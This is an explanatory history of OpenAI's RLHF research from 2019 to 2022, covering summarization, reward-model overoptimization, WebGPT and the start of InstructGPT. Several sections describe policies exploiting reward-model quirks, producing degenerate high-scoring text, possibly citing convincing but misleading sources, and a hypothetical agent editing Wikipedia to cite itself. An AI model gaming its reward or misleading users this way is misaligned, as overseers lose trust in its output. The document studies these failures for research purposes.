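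The copying was somewhat selective. On Reddit, the policy's summaries began with the same three words as the post 28 percent of the time, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post opened with a greeting like "hi" or "hello". The original GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so training with the reward model may have made the policy copy without affecting where it copied from.

Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset for statements that the source did not support. The copying model had been fine-tuned only on human choices. On Reddit, 26 of its summaries were accurate, compared with 6 from the original GPT-2, 8 from the model fine-tuned on human-written summaries and 11 from the model with both kinds of training. On news, the figures were 29, 6, 19 and 20. Models that wrote their own sentences often swapped names or merged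 two events. The model with both kinds of training scored highest on ROUGE, the standard automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, but labelers preferred the copying model.

Labelers may have been following their instructions, which told them to mark down information that was not in the text but did not tell them to mark down copying. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences, and these were accurate, so labelers would have chosen them and training would have made copying more common.

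That cannot explain why labelers preferred copied text to human-written summaries. The first three sentences of a post or article, which involve no training, beat the human-written summary 97 percent of the time on Reddit and 89 percent on news, so the preference must have come from the labelers. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper, attributed it to speed. Labelers wanted to work quickly, and they could follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it" because checking for copying takes almost no time. The researchers themselves thought the human-written summaries were accurate and better captured the overall message.

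The labelers probably used this shortcut, but nobody observed them doing so. The researchers' own preference is also hard to weigh. They often labeled samples themselves to check progress, but they were uneasy about publishing those numbers and did so only for the accuracy check.

Agreement rates are better evidence that the labelers and the researchers judged differently. With four options, random choices agree 25 percent of the time. Two of the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, so the task was ambiguous even for people trying to do it well. For agreement between a researcher and a labeler, the paper's main text gives 38 percent on sentiment and 46 percent on Reddit summaries, while a table in the appendix gives 44 and 38. Both sets of figures are above chance but below the agreement between researchers, which suggests that the labelers' choices only partly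 reflected what the researchers wanted.

As with the robot hand in 2017, the reward model seems to have accurately learned a mistaken preference. The researchers could see the robot hand's mistake on the screen, but here the measured results looked excellent, and the people whose judgments trained the model also evaluated it. Only a comparison with a very simple rule exposed the problem.

Ziegler and colleagues thought that asking labelers a less ambiguous question might help. A labeler choosing among four flawed summaries has to weigh, for example, a missing point against a grammatical error, and two honest people may weigh them differently. If the labeler instead describes what is wrong with one summary, a second person can confirm the problem even if they would weigh it differently, which makes careless work easier to spot.

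### The flipped sign

While reorganizing some code during the work on sentiment, a researcher introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to write the text that the reward model scored lowest.

A reversed reward usually produces gibberish. If the whole of R changes sign, the KL penalty becomes a bonus, and the policy gets more reward the further it drifts from normal English. But this bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled and the policy was still penalized for drifting. It learned to write fluent text with the lowest score it could get.

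The instructions had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only after the run had finished. The labelers were reading the policy's output as it got worse, but had no way to stop the run. The researchers suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production.

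The bug was ordinary and wasted only one training run. The result is memorable because the reward model had learned what people preferred, so reversing the sign of its scores trained the language model toward the text people would dislike most.

### Collecting labels while the policy learns

The 2017 experiments had shown that people need to keep judging new behavior as the policy improves, so the team had labelers judge the summarization policy's current output while it trained. The software refitted the reward model 19 times during a run and paused training if too few labels had arrived. Scale AI usually returned labels within about 30 minutes.

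The live system was hard to run. A bug in any one part stopped everything, and the researchers often had to switch the system off to find it. Quality control was a bigger problem. Scale AI checked its freelancers by mixing in questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed. Those questions used text from the original GPT-2, so they stood out more as the policy's writing changed. By the time a poor labeler had failed enough checks, some of their answers had already been used to train the reward model. The team often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had ended.

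It is unclear how much the continuous system helped. On the style tasks it made no difference. On summaries, labelers preferred its policy to one trained only on judgments of the original GPT-2's text, by 64 to 36 percent on Reddit and 65 to 35 on news. (The paper's introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit.) But each policy came from a single run, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that a similar gap in the ROUGE scores might be mostly noise. Labelers also preferred the Reddit model trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000, by 60 to 40 percent, which is hard to explain if the measurements are reliable.

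"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposed collecting labels in large batches instead of continuously, and freezing the reward model while the policy trains between batches. Labelers would then not have to answer within half an hour, and engineers could work on one part at a time. The team believed that data quality had been the limiting factor in the experiments, and planned to use batches in its next project.

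### Safety as a reason to build bigger models

Several people involved have since said they scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly, or even mainly, to do this kind of work. If so, a safety project contributed directly to the growth of large language models.

Dario Amodei led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and later became chief executive of Anthropic. He gave the fullest account of why the models were built on the Big Technology Podcast on July 30, 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said that the "original reason" for building them grew out of alignment work. He and his colleagues had tried RLHF on GPT-1, it had not worked on so small a model, and they scaled up to study it. In December 2024, in a filmed conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, he had called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Another co-founder immediately added that the safety team also worked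 on scaling because it thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously, and Amodei agreed.

Amodei's earlier statements are less definite. On March 4, 2022, in an interview that Matuschak excerpts in *Anthropic AI*, he described the group's work at OpenAI as a bet on "scaling plus safety". On August 8, 2023, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the debate and amplification proposals of 2018 had run into the limits of the models, since two systems can't hold a debate worth judging unless they can argue coherently. He also gave reasons for scaling that were unrelated to safety. From 2014 onward he had noticed that models in one field after another improved with more data and computing power, and Radford's GPT-1 had convinced him that a good language model was "halfway to everywhere". Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, credits the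 team that studied scaling laws, the regular way in which language models improve with size, and says that those results partly justified training GPT-3.

Amodei's statements from the time are better evidence of his motives than his later account, because people's memories of their motives tend to become tidier, and by 2022 he ran a company whose rationale was that safety research needs the most advanced models. His account is supported by a 2019 interview in which he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. The author lists are also consistent with his account, since Amodei, Radford and Jeffrey Wu worked on both GPT-2 and the 2019 fine-tuning paper.

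"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" only partly supports the claim. It says that language models were probably not ready for debate or amplification in full, which is a reason to want better ones. But it attributes its disappointing summaries to the quality of the labels, not to the size of GPT-2. It also shows the method working on a 124-million-parameter version, about as large as GPT-1, although only on the easy task of writing text that the review classifier scored highly.

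The evidence is therefore fairly good that the wish to do RLHF was one reason OpenAI built GPT-2. It is weaker for GPT-3, because the scaling results were a separate reason to build it. Hao also reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to get ahead of other developers so that it would have time to make its models safe before releasing them, and that Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman each backed a very large model for reasons unrelated to human feedback. "The whole reason" may describe what Amodei's own group wanted, but OpenAI had other reasons to spend the money.

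## Summarizing Reddit posts and books, 2020–2021

Ziegler and colleagues had blamed their disappointing summaries on the labels, so the next project changed the labeling process. By then, Christiano had taken over the Reflection team from Irving. In September 2020 the team published a second attempt at summarizing Reddit posts, using larger models and working much more closely with its labelers.

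### Working with the labelers

Before writing the labeling instructions, the researchers compared many summaries alongside a few labelers and discussed their disagreements. They then recruited more labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by hurrying. New labelers went through paid training, in which they could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Afterward they could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours and sometimes on video calls. The researchers dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

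The researchers also changed the labeling task. A labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The labeler then read the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, which summary was better and how confident they were.

Stiennon and colleagues collected these judgments in large batches, as the 2019 paper had recommended. After each batch they trained a new reward model on all the judgments so far, trained new policies against it, and used those policies' summaries in later batches. They trained four generations of reward model this way, with no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample from.

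On a test set of paired summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Random choices would agree half the time. The margins of error overlap, so labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Across all the training data, labelers agreed with researchers about 73 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the task, since researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95 percent of the time.

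The models had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, up from 774 million in 2019. The team also used a separate value network for PPO's running estimate of the expected score, because updating that estimate inside the policy could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining.

### Results on Reddit and on news

The team used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary written by its poster. About two thirds dealt with relationships. Labelers evaluated a model by comparing its summaries with the posters' own.

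Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those Reddit users had written for their own posts 61 percent of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, beat them 43 percent of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model beat them about 70 percent of the time.

Some of this advantage came from length. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which can include more of the post and which labelers tended to prefer. Statistically correcting for length lowered the feedback models' scores against the post authors' summaries by about 5 points, leaving the larger model at about 65 percent. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

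The 2020 models did not repeat the copying seen in 2019. Measured by overlapping word pairs, 46 percent of the larger feedback model's text came from the post, slightly less than for the supervised model. The 2020 labelers also gave poor ratings to the kind of simple copying that labelers had preferred in 2019. This is good evidence that the earlier result came from how people had labeled the summaries.

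Beating the posters' own summaries was a modest achievement, though. Labelers gave those summaries the top score of 7 only 23 percent of the time, against 45 percent for the larger feedback model's. The experiment also did not compare the feedback model with a supervised model trained on good summaries that had taken labelers as many hours to produce. The feedback model's training data had taken thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the team could not afford to pay for as many hours of writing. It was therefore unclear whether the gain came from learning from comparisons or from spending more on human work.

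The researchers also ran the Reddit models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written summary | 314 | 5.54 |
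| 6.7-billion-parameter model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model, human feedback on Reddit only | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model, supervised on Reddit only | 127 | 4.41 |

The feedback model nearly matched a model of the same size that had been trained on news, though its summaries were only a little over half as long. Copying the opening of the article still scored highest, as it had in 2019, so the researchers read 143 of the judgments to see whether the labelers had made mistakes again. In 20 of them, the labeler had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the human-written summary. Thirteen of those 20 summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The news sites had written the summaries as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. The labelers' preference was reasonable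 here, which suggests that carelessness was only part of the reason for the 2019 result on news.

The team released its 64,832 comparisons, and other researchers have since used them to test RLHF methods. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the training process on this data with the openly available Pythia models. They trained models of three sizes, with four runs at each size, and found, as OpenAI had, that larger models wrote better summaries. Their best model with 6.9 billion parameters beat the Reddit posters' own summaries nearly 80 percent of the time. The models trained with human feedback also beat supervised ones at every summary length.

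The reproduction supports the training method more than the exact percentages. The judge was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, which may be biased toward longer summaries. The reproduction also reused OpenAI's human judgments, so it could not test whether another team would have collected equally good ones.

### What happens when training pushes too hard

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could train against a reward model before its scores stopped reflecting human preferences. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time so that the policy could optimize more strongly for reward. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

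The summaries improved with light training against the reward model. As training continued, the reward model predicted further gains while the labelers' ratings fell, and at the extreme its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The same kind of overoptimization had occurred in the Pong experiments.

The paper includes summaries from a policy whose KL divergence from its starting model had reached 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final policies. One Reddit user had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy summarized his post as "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The other summaries repeat the same misspelled phrases whatever the post is about, and most end with a plea such as "pls halp", but they still give the rough gist of each post.

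The reward model had been trained only on fairly ordinary summaries, and it also had quirks that a policy could exploit. In one test, the researchers took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the altered summary about two thirds of the time, probably because so many other posts in the data do ask for advice. The 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the original about three quarters of the time.

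Huang and colleagues ran into the problem by accident. Two of their four smallest policies drifted much further from the starting model than the others and earned higher rewards, but they began running whole sentences together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Human judgments are too expensive to trace this curve precisely, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then train a policy against a small model and check the gold score at every point.

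They also explained why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true quality plus random error. Choosing the answer with the highest score then favors answers with errors that raise their scores, as well as good answers. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, and both follow bell curves, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This kind of error makes quality improve more slowly than the scores suggest, but it cannot make the answers worse. The fall in quality must therefore have other causes, such as a policy producing text that the reward model scores far too high.

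Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started as, and let R be the gold score, set to 0 at the start. For best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, the data fitted

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning they fitted

R = d(α − β log d)

The number α measures how quickly quality rises at first, and β measures how strongly the errors reduce it. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

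Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size were hardly better than chance. Larger policies were no more prone to overoptimization than smaller ones. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping the training early. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

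They could not find a clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

In this reasoning, training is a search for the best of many random draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. That limit is about 4.5 for 10,000 comparisons and 4.9 for 100,000, even in the ideal case where every answer would suit every prompt. Ten times as much data raises it by about a tenth. The rule also suggests that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a policy that diverges further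 has no more information to draw on and may start exploiting errors.

In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the rule fitted the results closely. These tests and those by Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human labelers. They are good evidence for the shape of the curve, but a team with human labelers can't use them to predict where its own peak will be.

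### Books, one part at a time

A labeler can read a Reddit post in a minute or two, but checking a summary of a novel means reading the novel, which took labelers more than 12 hours on average. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted to train a model to summarize books without asking labelers to read them in full. They estimated that labelers could otherwise have covered at most 2,000 books in the time available.

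They split the task into smaller ones, an approach called task decomposition. A typical book went through these steps:

1. A simple program cuts the book into about 200 parts of around 600 tokens each, at chapter breaks where it can.
2. The model summarizes each part in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighboring summaries, and the model summarizes the joined text. This leaves about 20 summaries.
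4. The program and model repeat the process until a single summary of at most 384 tokens remains.

A single version of GPT-3 wrote the summaries at every level. It received each part along with as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, which gave it some context on the story so far.

Training followed the method of the Reddit project, except that labelers wrote the example summaries themselves and worked on one small task at a time. At higher levels, labelers read the summaries from the level below and judged only whether the new summary represented them well, so they did not have to read the book. The team began with the parts at the start of each book and moved up a level once those summaries looked reasonable, because labelers cannot usefully judge a summary of bad summaries.

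The book project also included a test that the Reddit work lacked, in which the same labelers both wrote and compared summaries. The researchers trained 6-billion-parameter models to summarize single parts of books. At 10,000 labels in total, a model trained on equal numbers of written summaries and comparisons was about as good as one trained only on written summaries. At 20,000, it was clearly better. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect, so the advantage was larger for the same hours of work. Learning from comparisons therefore helped in a way that more written summaries did not, at least once the model could already write a decent summary.

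### How good the book summaries were

To test the complete summaries, the researchers needed people who had read the books, and the books could not be in GPT-3's training data. Contamination was a problem. Without a summary, GPT-3 answered questions about the books and films in one standard test about as well as the best systems available. When the researchers gave the summarizer a Harry Potter book with the characters renamed, its summary used Voldemort's original name.

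"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" (2021) tested models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads. Two labelers read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent. Human-written summaries averaged about 6. On average the model's summaries were much worse than people's, but clearly better than those of a model trained only to imitate examples.

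Labelers complained most often that the model confused characters and credited them with things others had done. It also had trouble picking out what mattered. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. Many summaries read like lists of events.

Some of these failures come from splitting the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. In a mystery, a detail may matter only because of something revealed 200 pages later, so the summary of its part may leave it out. A slow change in two characters' feelings for each other may be too slight in any one part for its summary to include.

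Errors also build up as the model combines summaries, and more training at the higher levels did not fix this. A model trained only to summarize the first 10 to 13 parts of each book and combine those summaries did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. The team's last 175-billion-parameter model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggested that labelers may have given less reliable judgments at the higher levels, where the summaries they worked from were often muddled. They never found the cause, and could not rule out a bug or bad luck in training.

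### Supervising work that takes too long to check

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) used book summaries to study how people could check models' work. The team expected checking to get harder as models improved, so that people would need help from other models. Labelers used model-written summaries of smaller sections, which let them judge a summary of a long stretch of text in minutes.

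Wu and colleagues described the method as a form of iterated amplification in which a fixed program, rather than a person or a model, divides the task. OpenAI called it the first large-scale experimental work on supervising tasks that are hard for people to check. A novel suited the purpose because a person can still check a summary by spending the 12 hours to read the book, so the researchers had ratings to compare with.

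By those ratings, a model trained on labelers' judgments of small pieces improved on imitation and sometimes matched a person, even though the labelers never judged the task as a whole during training. But the method relies on handling the pieces separately, which often isn't possible in fiction.

It also kept labelers from catching some mistakes. If a summary wrongly said that a character had received a marriage proposal, and the next summary up repeated it, a labeler comparing the two would mark the repetition as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against the book, using the lower summaries as a guide and checking the original text whenever something seemed wrong. They chose the simpler method because it was easier to build and their models could read only 2,048 tokens at once, about three and a half of the parts they had cut the book into.

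## WebGPT, 2021

With enough time, labelers can check a summary against the original text, but an answer to an open question comes with no such text, and GPT-3 often gave fluent answers that were wrong. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and quote the passages it used, so that labelers could check its claims without researching the subject themselves.

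### Where the project came from

John Schulman led OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, and moved it to language models after GPT-3. On the podcast Talk RL in 2022, he traced WebGPT to two sources. One was World of Bits, an early OpenAI project on agents that used a web browser by looking at images of the pages. The project was far too early, and OpenAI dropped it for several years. GPT-3 could read the text of a page, which made the idea worth another try. The other was the number of factual errors the team noticed once they started using GPT-3.

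The acknowledgments in the WebGPT paper point to a third source of the project, OpenAI's alignment researchers. They thank Beth Barnes, who also wrote *Risks from AI persuasion*, and Paul Christiano for suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei for suggesting work on factual errors. Schulman did not mention any of them on the podcast. He recalled brainstorming and going through some documents before the team settled on answering questions with the help of the web. The two accounts are compatible, but neither shows how much the project depended on Barnes and Christiano's suggestion.

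Schulman, Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and Suchir Balaji led the project together, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang, who had worked on the summarization projects, advised them, and Wu also contributed to the code.

Hilton had an alignment motive of his own. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), he argued that building truthful language models was good practice for aligning much more powerful systems. A model that says something it could have known was false is failing to do what people want, even though it is able to. Hilton credited Barnes's writing and unpublished ideas of Christiano and Amodei. He thought that a version of WebGPT aimed purely at capabilities would have focused much less on human feedback.

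The team began with TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, and Schulman said that giving the model web search improved its accuracy fairly easily. In a later test, GPT-3 answered 58.7 percent of these questions correctly on its own and 69.5 percent when it could also read WebGPT's answer. By then the team had moved on to questions that need paragraph-long answers, mostly from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

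### A browser made of text

The team built a browser that turns each web page into plain text. At every step, the model receives a summary containing the question, its past actions and the part of the page it has reached. It replies with one command, and the browser carries it out and writes a new summary. This summary is the model's only memory of what it has done.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
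| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where the given words appear |
| Scroll, top, back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| End, with an answer | Stops browsing and starts writing |
| End, without an answer | Stops because the question is nonsense or controversial |

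The quote command works only if the passage appears on the page, so the model can't invent a quotation. The browser saves the passage with the page's title and the site's name. When browsing ends, the model receives the question and its saved passages, and writes an answer that cites them by number.

In one example the researchers picked at random, the question was why people consider certain words bad. The model saved five passages from three websites. Its answer cited only two of the passages, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page, and the answer's last sentence repeated the station's wording almost exactly.

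To stop the model from copying existing answers, the researchers removed Reddit and Quora from the search results. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or with the Reddit answer used for comparison.

### What the labelers did

GPT-3 had never seen the browser's commands, so people had to demonstrate them. Contractors gave 6,209 demonstrations by answering questions in a version of the browser with buttons, and the software recorded each action as a command. Contractors also made 21,548 comparisons between two answers to the same question. OpenAI used about 16,000 of these to train the final reward models and the rest for evaluation.

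A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, and collecting all the data took more than 5,000 hours. Comparisons in 2017 had taken only seconds. The team found its 56 contractors through Upwork and the data company Surge AI. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and five of them supplied about half of the data.

The instructions had labelers judge whether each claim was supported, either by a reliable reference or as common knowledge, and did not ask them to find out whether the answer was true. Schulman explained that the questions covered science, history and current events, which labelers did not necessarily know anything about. It is also easier to write clear rules for judging support than for judging truth. DeepMind's GopherCite, published three months later, used quotations for the same purpose.

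Labelers rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked each claim for support and relevance, compared the answers on several qualities and then gave an overall preference. They agreed with researchers 74 percent of the time and with each other 73 percent, close to the figures for Reddit summaries.

A labeler might spend half an hour on a comparison, but only the overall preference ("better", "worse" or "equal") went into training. Nakano and colleagues tried training the reward model to predict the other ratings as well, but this did not improve its accuracy much. Schulman called this a "frustrating finding" on Talk RL and said other projects had run into it too.

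### Four training methods

The researchers used versions of GPT-3 with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Their methods included the three stages OpenAI had used for summaries: supervised fine-tuning (which the paper calls behavior cloning), reward modeling, and reinforcement learning with PPO. The behavior cloning model learned the demonstrators' commands as well as their answers, and the reward model scored each answer together with its references. In reinforcement learning, each attempt covered both browsing and answering and received a single score at the end. After each attempt, the policy wrote 15 more answers from the same quotations, which roughly halved the number of attempts it needed.

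The fourth method was best-of-n, or rejection sampling. The imitation model browses afresh for each of its n answers, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. This method needs no further training, but every question takes n times as much computing.

### How good the answers were

The best system was the 175-billion-parameter imitation model with best-of-64. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. Imitation alone would not be expected to exceed 50 percent, so this is evidence that the comparisons helped. OpenAI's announcement describes the two sets of answers as similarly accurate, so the gain was not in accuracy. The judges followed the same procedure as the labelers whose comparisons had trained the reward model, a limitation shared with the GPT-2 project.

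The second test compared the system's answers with the top-voted Reddit answers. The researchers removed the references and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69 percent of the time. The best earlier system, which used far less computing, was preferred 23 percent of the time. The researchers gave this test less weight because many questions on the forum get only a few careless answers, and because people go there for original explanations, which the instructions had not asked WebGPT to provide.

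Hilton had helped write the third test, TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75 percent of the time, and both true and informative 54 percent of the time. The reply "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative, and GPT-3 gave it to 49 percent of the questions when its prompt encouraged caution. WebGPT nearly always tried to answer, but still did better than GPT-3 on both measures, though worse than people. It answered a question about what happens if you smash a mirror by saying that you might cut yourself. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, it relied on a poor source and replied that thought alone can make a wish come true.

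WebGPT answered each question separately. Schulman told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that people who ask a question usually want to ask a follow-up, so the next version had to hold a conversation. Work on that version led to ChatGPT.

### Best-of-64 against reinforcement learning

The researchers also compared both ways of using the reward model with plain imitation, at the 175-billion-parameter size. Labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's answers 68 percent of the time, and the reinforcement learning policy's answers to the imitation model's 58 percent of the time. On the reward model's scale, these are gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points. Applying best-of-n to the reinforcement learning policy gave little improvement over best-of-n alone, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their main evaluations, and the best WebGPT system was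 trained on human feedback without it.

Both methods used the same reward model, so the difference must come from how they used it. Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons:

- Sixty-four attempts use much more computing than one, which may help in itself.
- The web is unpredictable. With many attempts, the system can visit many more sites and judge afterward which ones were useful.
- Most of the answers in the reward model's training data came from imitation models and best-of-n. The reward model may therefore have been easier for a reinforcement learning policy to exploit.
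- Reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, and best-of-n has almost none.

The third reason is consistent with how far each method moved from the imitation model. Choosing the best of 64 answers can't make any answer more than 64 times as likely as it was under the imitation model, so the KL divergence is at most ln 64, or about 4.2. The researchers stopped the reinforcement learning run when its divergence reached about 12, by which point the policy had moved much further than best-of-64 and gained less.

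Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from. This may be why combining the two methods helped so little.

The result shows that the comparisons and the reward model could produce most of the benefit without PPO. It does not show that reinforcement learning is generally the weaker method, because the reward model's training data favored best-of-n. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling its parameters added about 0.4.

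The researchers also found that tuning the imitation model more carefully, by adjusting the length of its training and the randomness of its output, closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. Comparing RLHF with a carelessly tuned baseline will therefore overstate what RLHF adds.

Best-of-64 has a drawback for a product, because the system has to browse and write 64 times for every question. Reinforcement learning moves the extra computation into training, and the finished policy answers once. Nakano and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning was useful when computing power for answering was limited.

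### Convincing answers

Judging whether a claim is supported is easier than judging whether it is true, but it lets the model earn a high score by quoting the passages that labelers will find most convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The researchers thought they already saw signs of this, since WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question.

The researchers tested this by asking a skeptical, a neutral and a believing question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. One believing question was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Believing questions seemed to produce more inaccurate answers, but the sample was too small to be sure. The models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording had no clear effect on this. The test therefore gave only weak evidence that WebGPT was picking convincing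 sources, although a more capable model would have the same incentive to do so. The researchers' suggested remedies included debate, one of the 2018 proposals.

WebGPT could mislead users as well. It made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its citations made those it did make look more authoritative, and people already tend to trust automated systems too much. It also made assumptions that users might not notice. Of 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?", 20 contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture.

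### A model on the live web

WebGPT used the real web during training as well as afterward. Nakano and colleagues warned, for example, that a model that could fill in forms might edit a Wikipedia page and then cite it. No demonstrator would have shown it how to do this, but if the policy tried it by chance and scored well, reinforcement learning would probably make it do so again.

The WebGPT paper described the actual risk of giving the model web access as very low, because WebGPT could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and was nowhere near capable enough to get around those limits. It said developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving more capable models web access, including during training, and proposed tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its access.

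A broader objection was that the project would encourage others to train agents on the open internet. Hilton took the concern seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that a very capable model could do harm with even slight access to the outside world, so only severe restrictions would make anyone much safer, and these would hinder research. He also argued that working with weak models exposes problems while the consequences are still small, and gives laboratories practice at handling them. The second argument is stronger, because the first could equally be a reason to accept severe restrictions despite their effect on research. Hilton did suggest that researchers should think carefully before training models on tasks that require them to change something in the real world.

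## InstructGPT, 2021–2022

OpenAI had trained its summarization models and WebGPT for one kind of task each. GPT-3 could attempt almost any task, but it often did something other than what people asked. Ouyang and colleagues gave the 175-billion-parameter version a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list. It produced a single line, an instruction to bake the dish for 20 to 25 minutes, which was probably the recipe's next step. When they asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments on other subjects.

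GPT-3 users learned to write their requests as text for the model to continue. To get a summary, they would type a few articles with their summaries before the new article, so that the model would continue the pattern. Long Ouyang described this practice in Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview with two of the project's researchers. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to need only a plain request.

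### From the summarization team to the API

In 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface), which let other companies' software send text to the model and receive its reply. Soon afterward, members of the Reflection team, which had done the summarization work, thought of applying the same method to the model customers were using. Ryan Lowe, the other researcher in the Arize interview, said that Christiano wrote the original proposal.

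Lowe had worked on the Reddit summaries and came to lead this effort, which grew into a separate team. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the original team, which OpenAI renamed the Alignment team. The InstructGPT paper has 20 authors, with Lowe and Leike as team leads. Ouyang told Arize that the alignment researchers mainly wanted to bring models more in line with what people want, and that this sometimes also made the models better.

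### Prompts from labelers and customers

The team needed instructions to train the model on, but GPT-3's customers seldom wrote any, so labelers wrote the first prompts. Some prompts were whatever task the labeler could think of, some were an instruction with several worked examples, and others were based on the planned uses people had described when they applied for access to the API.

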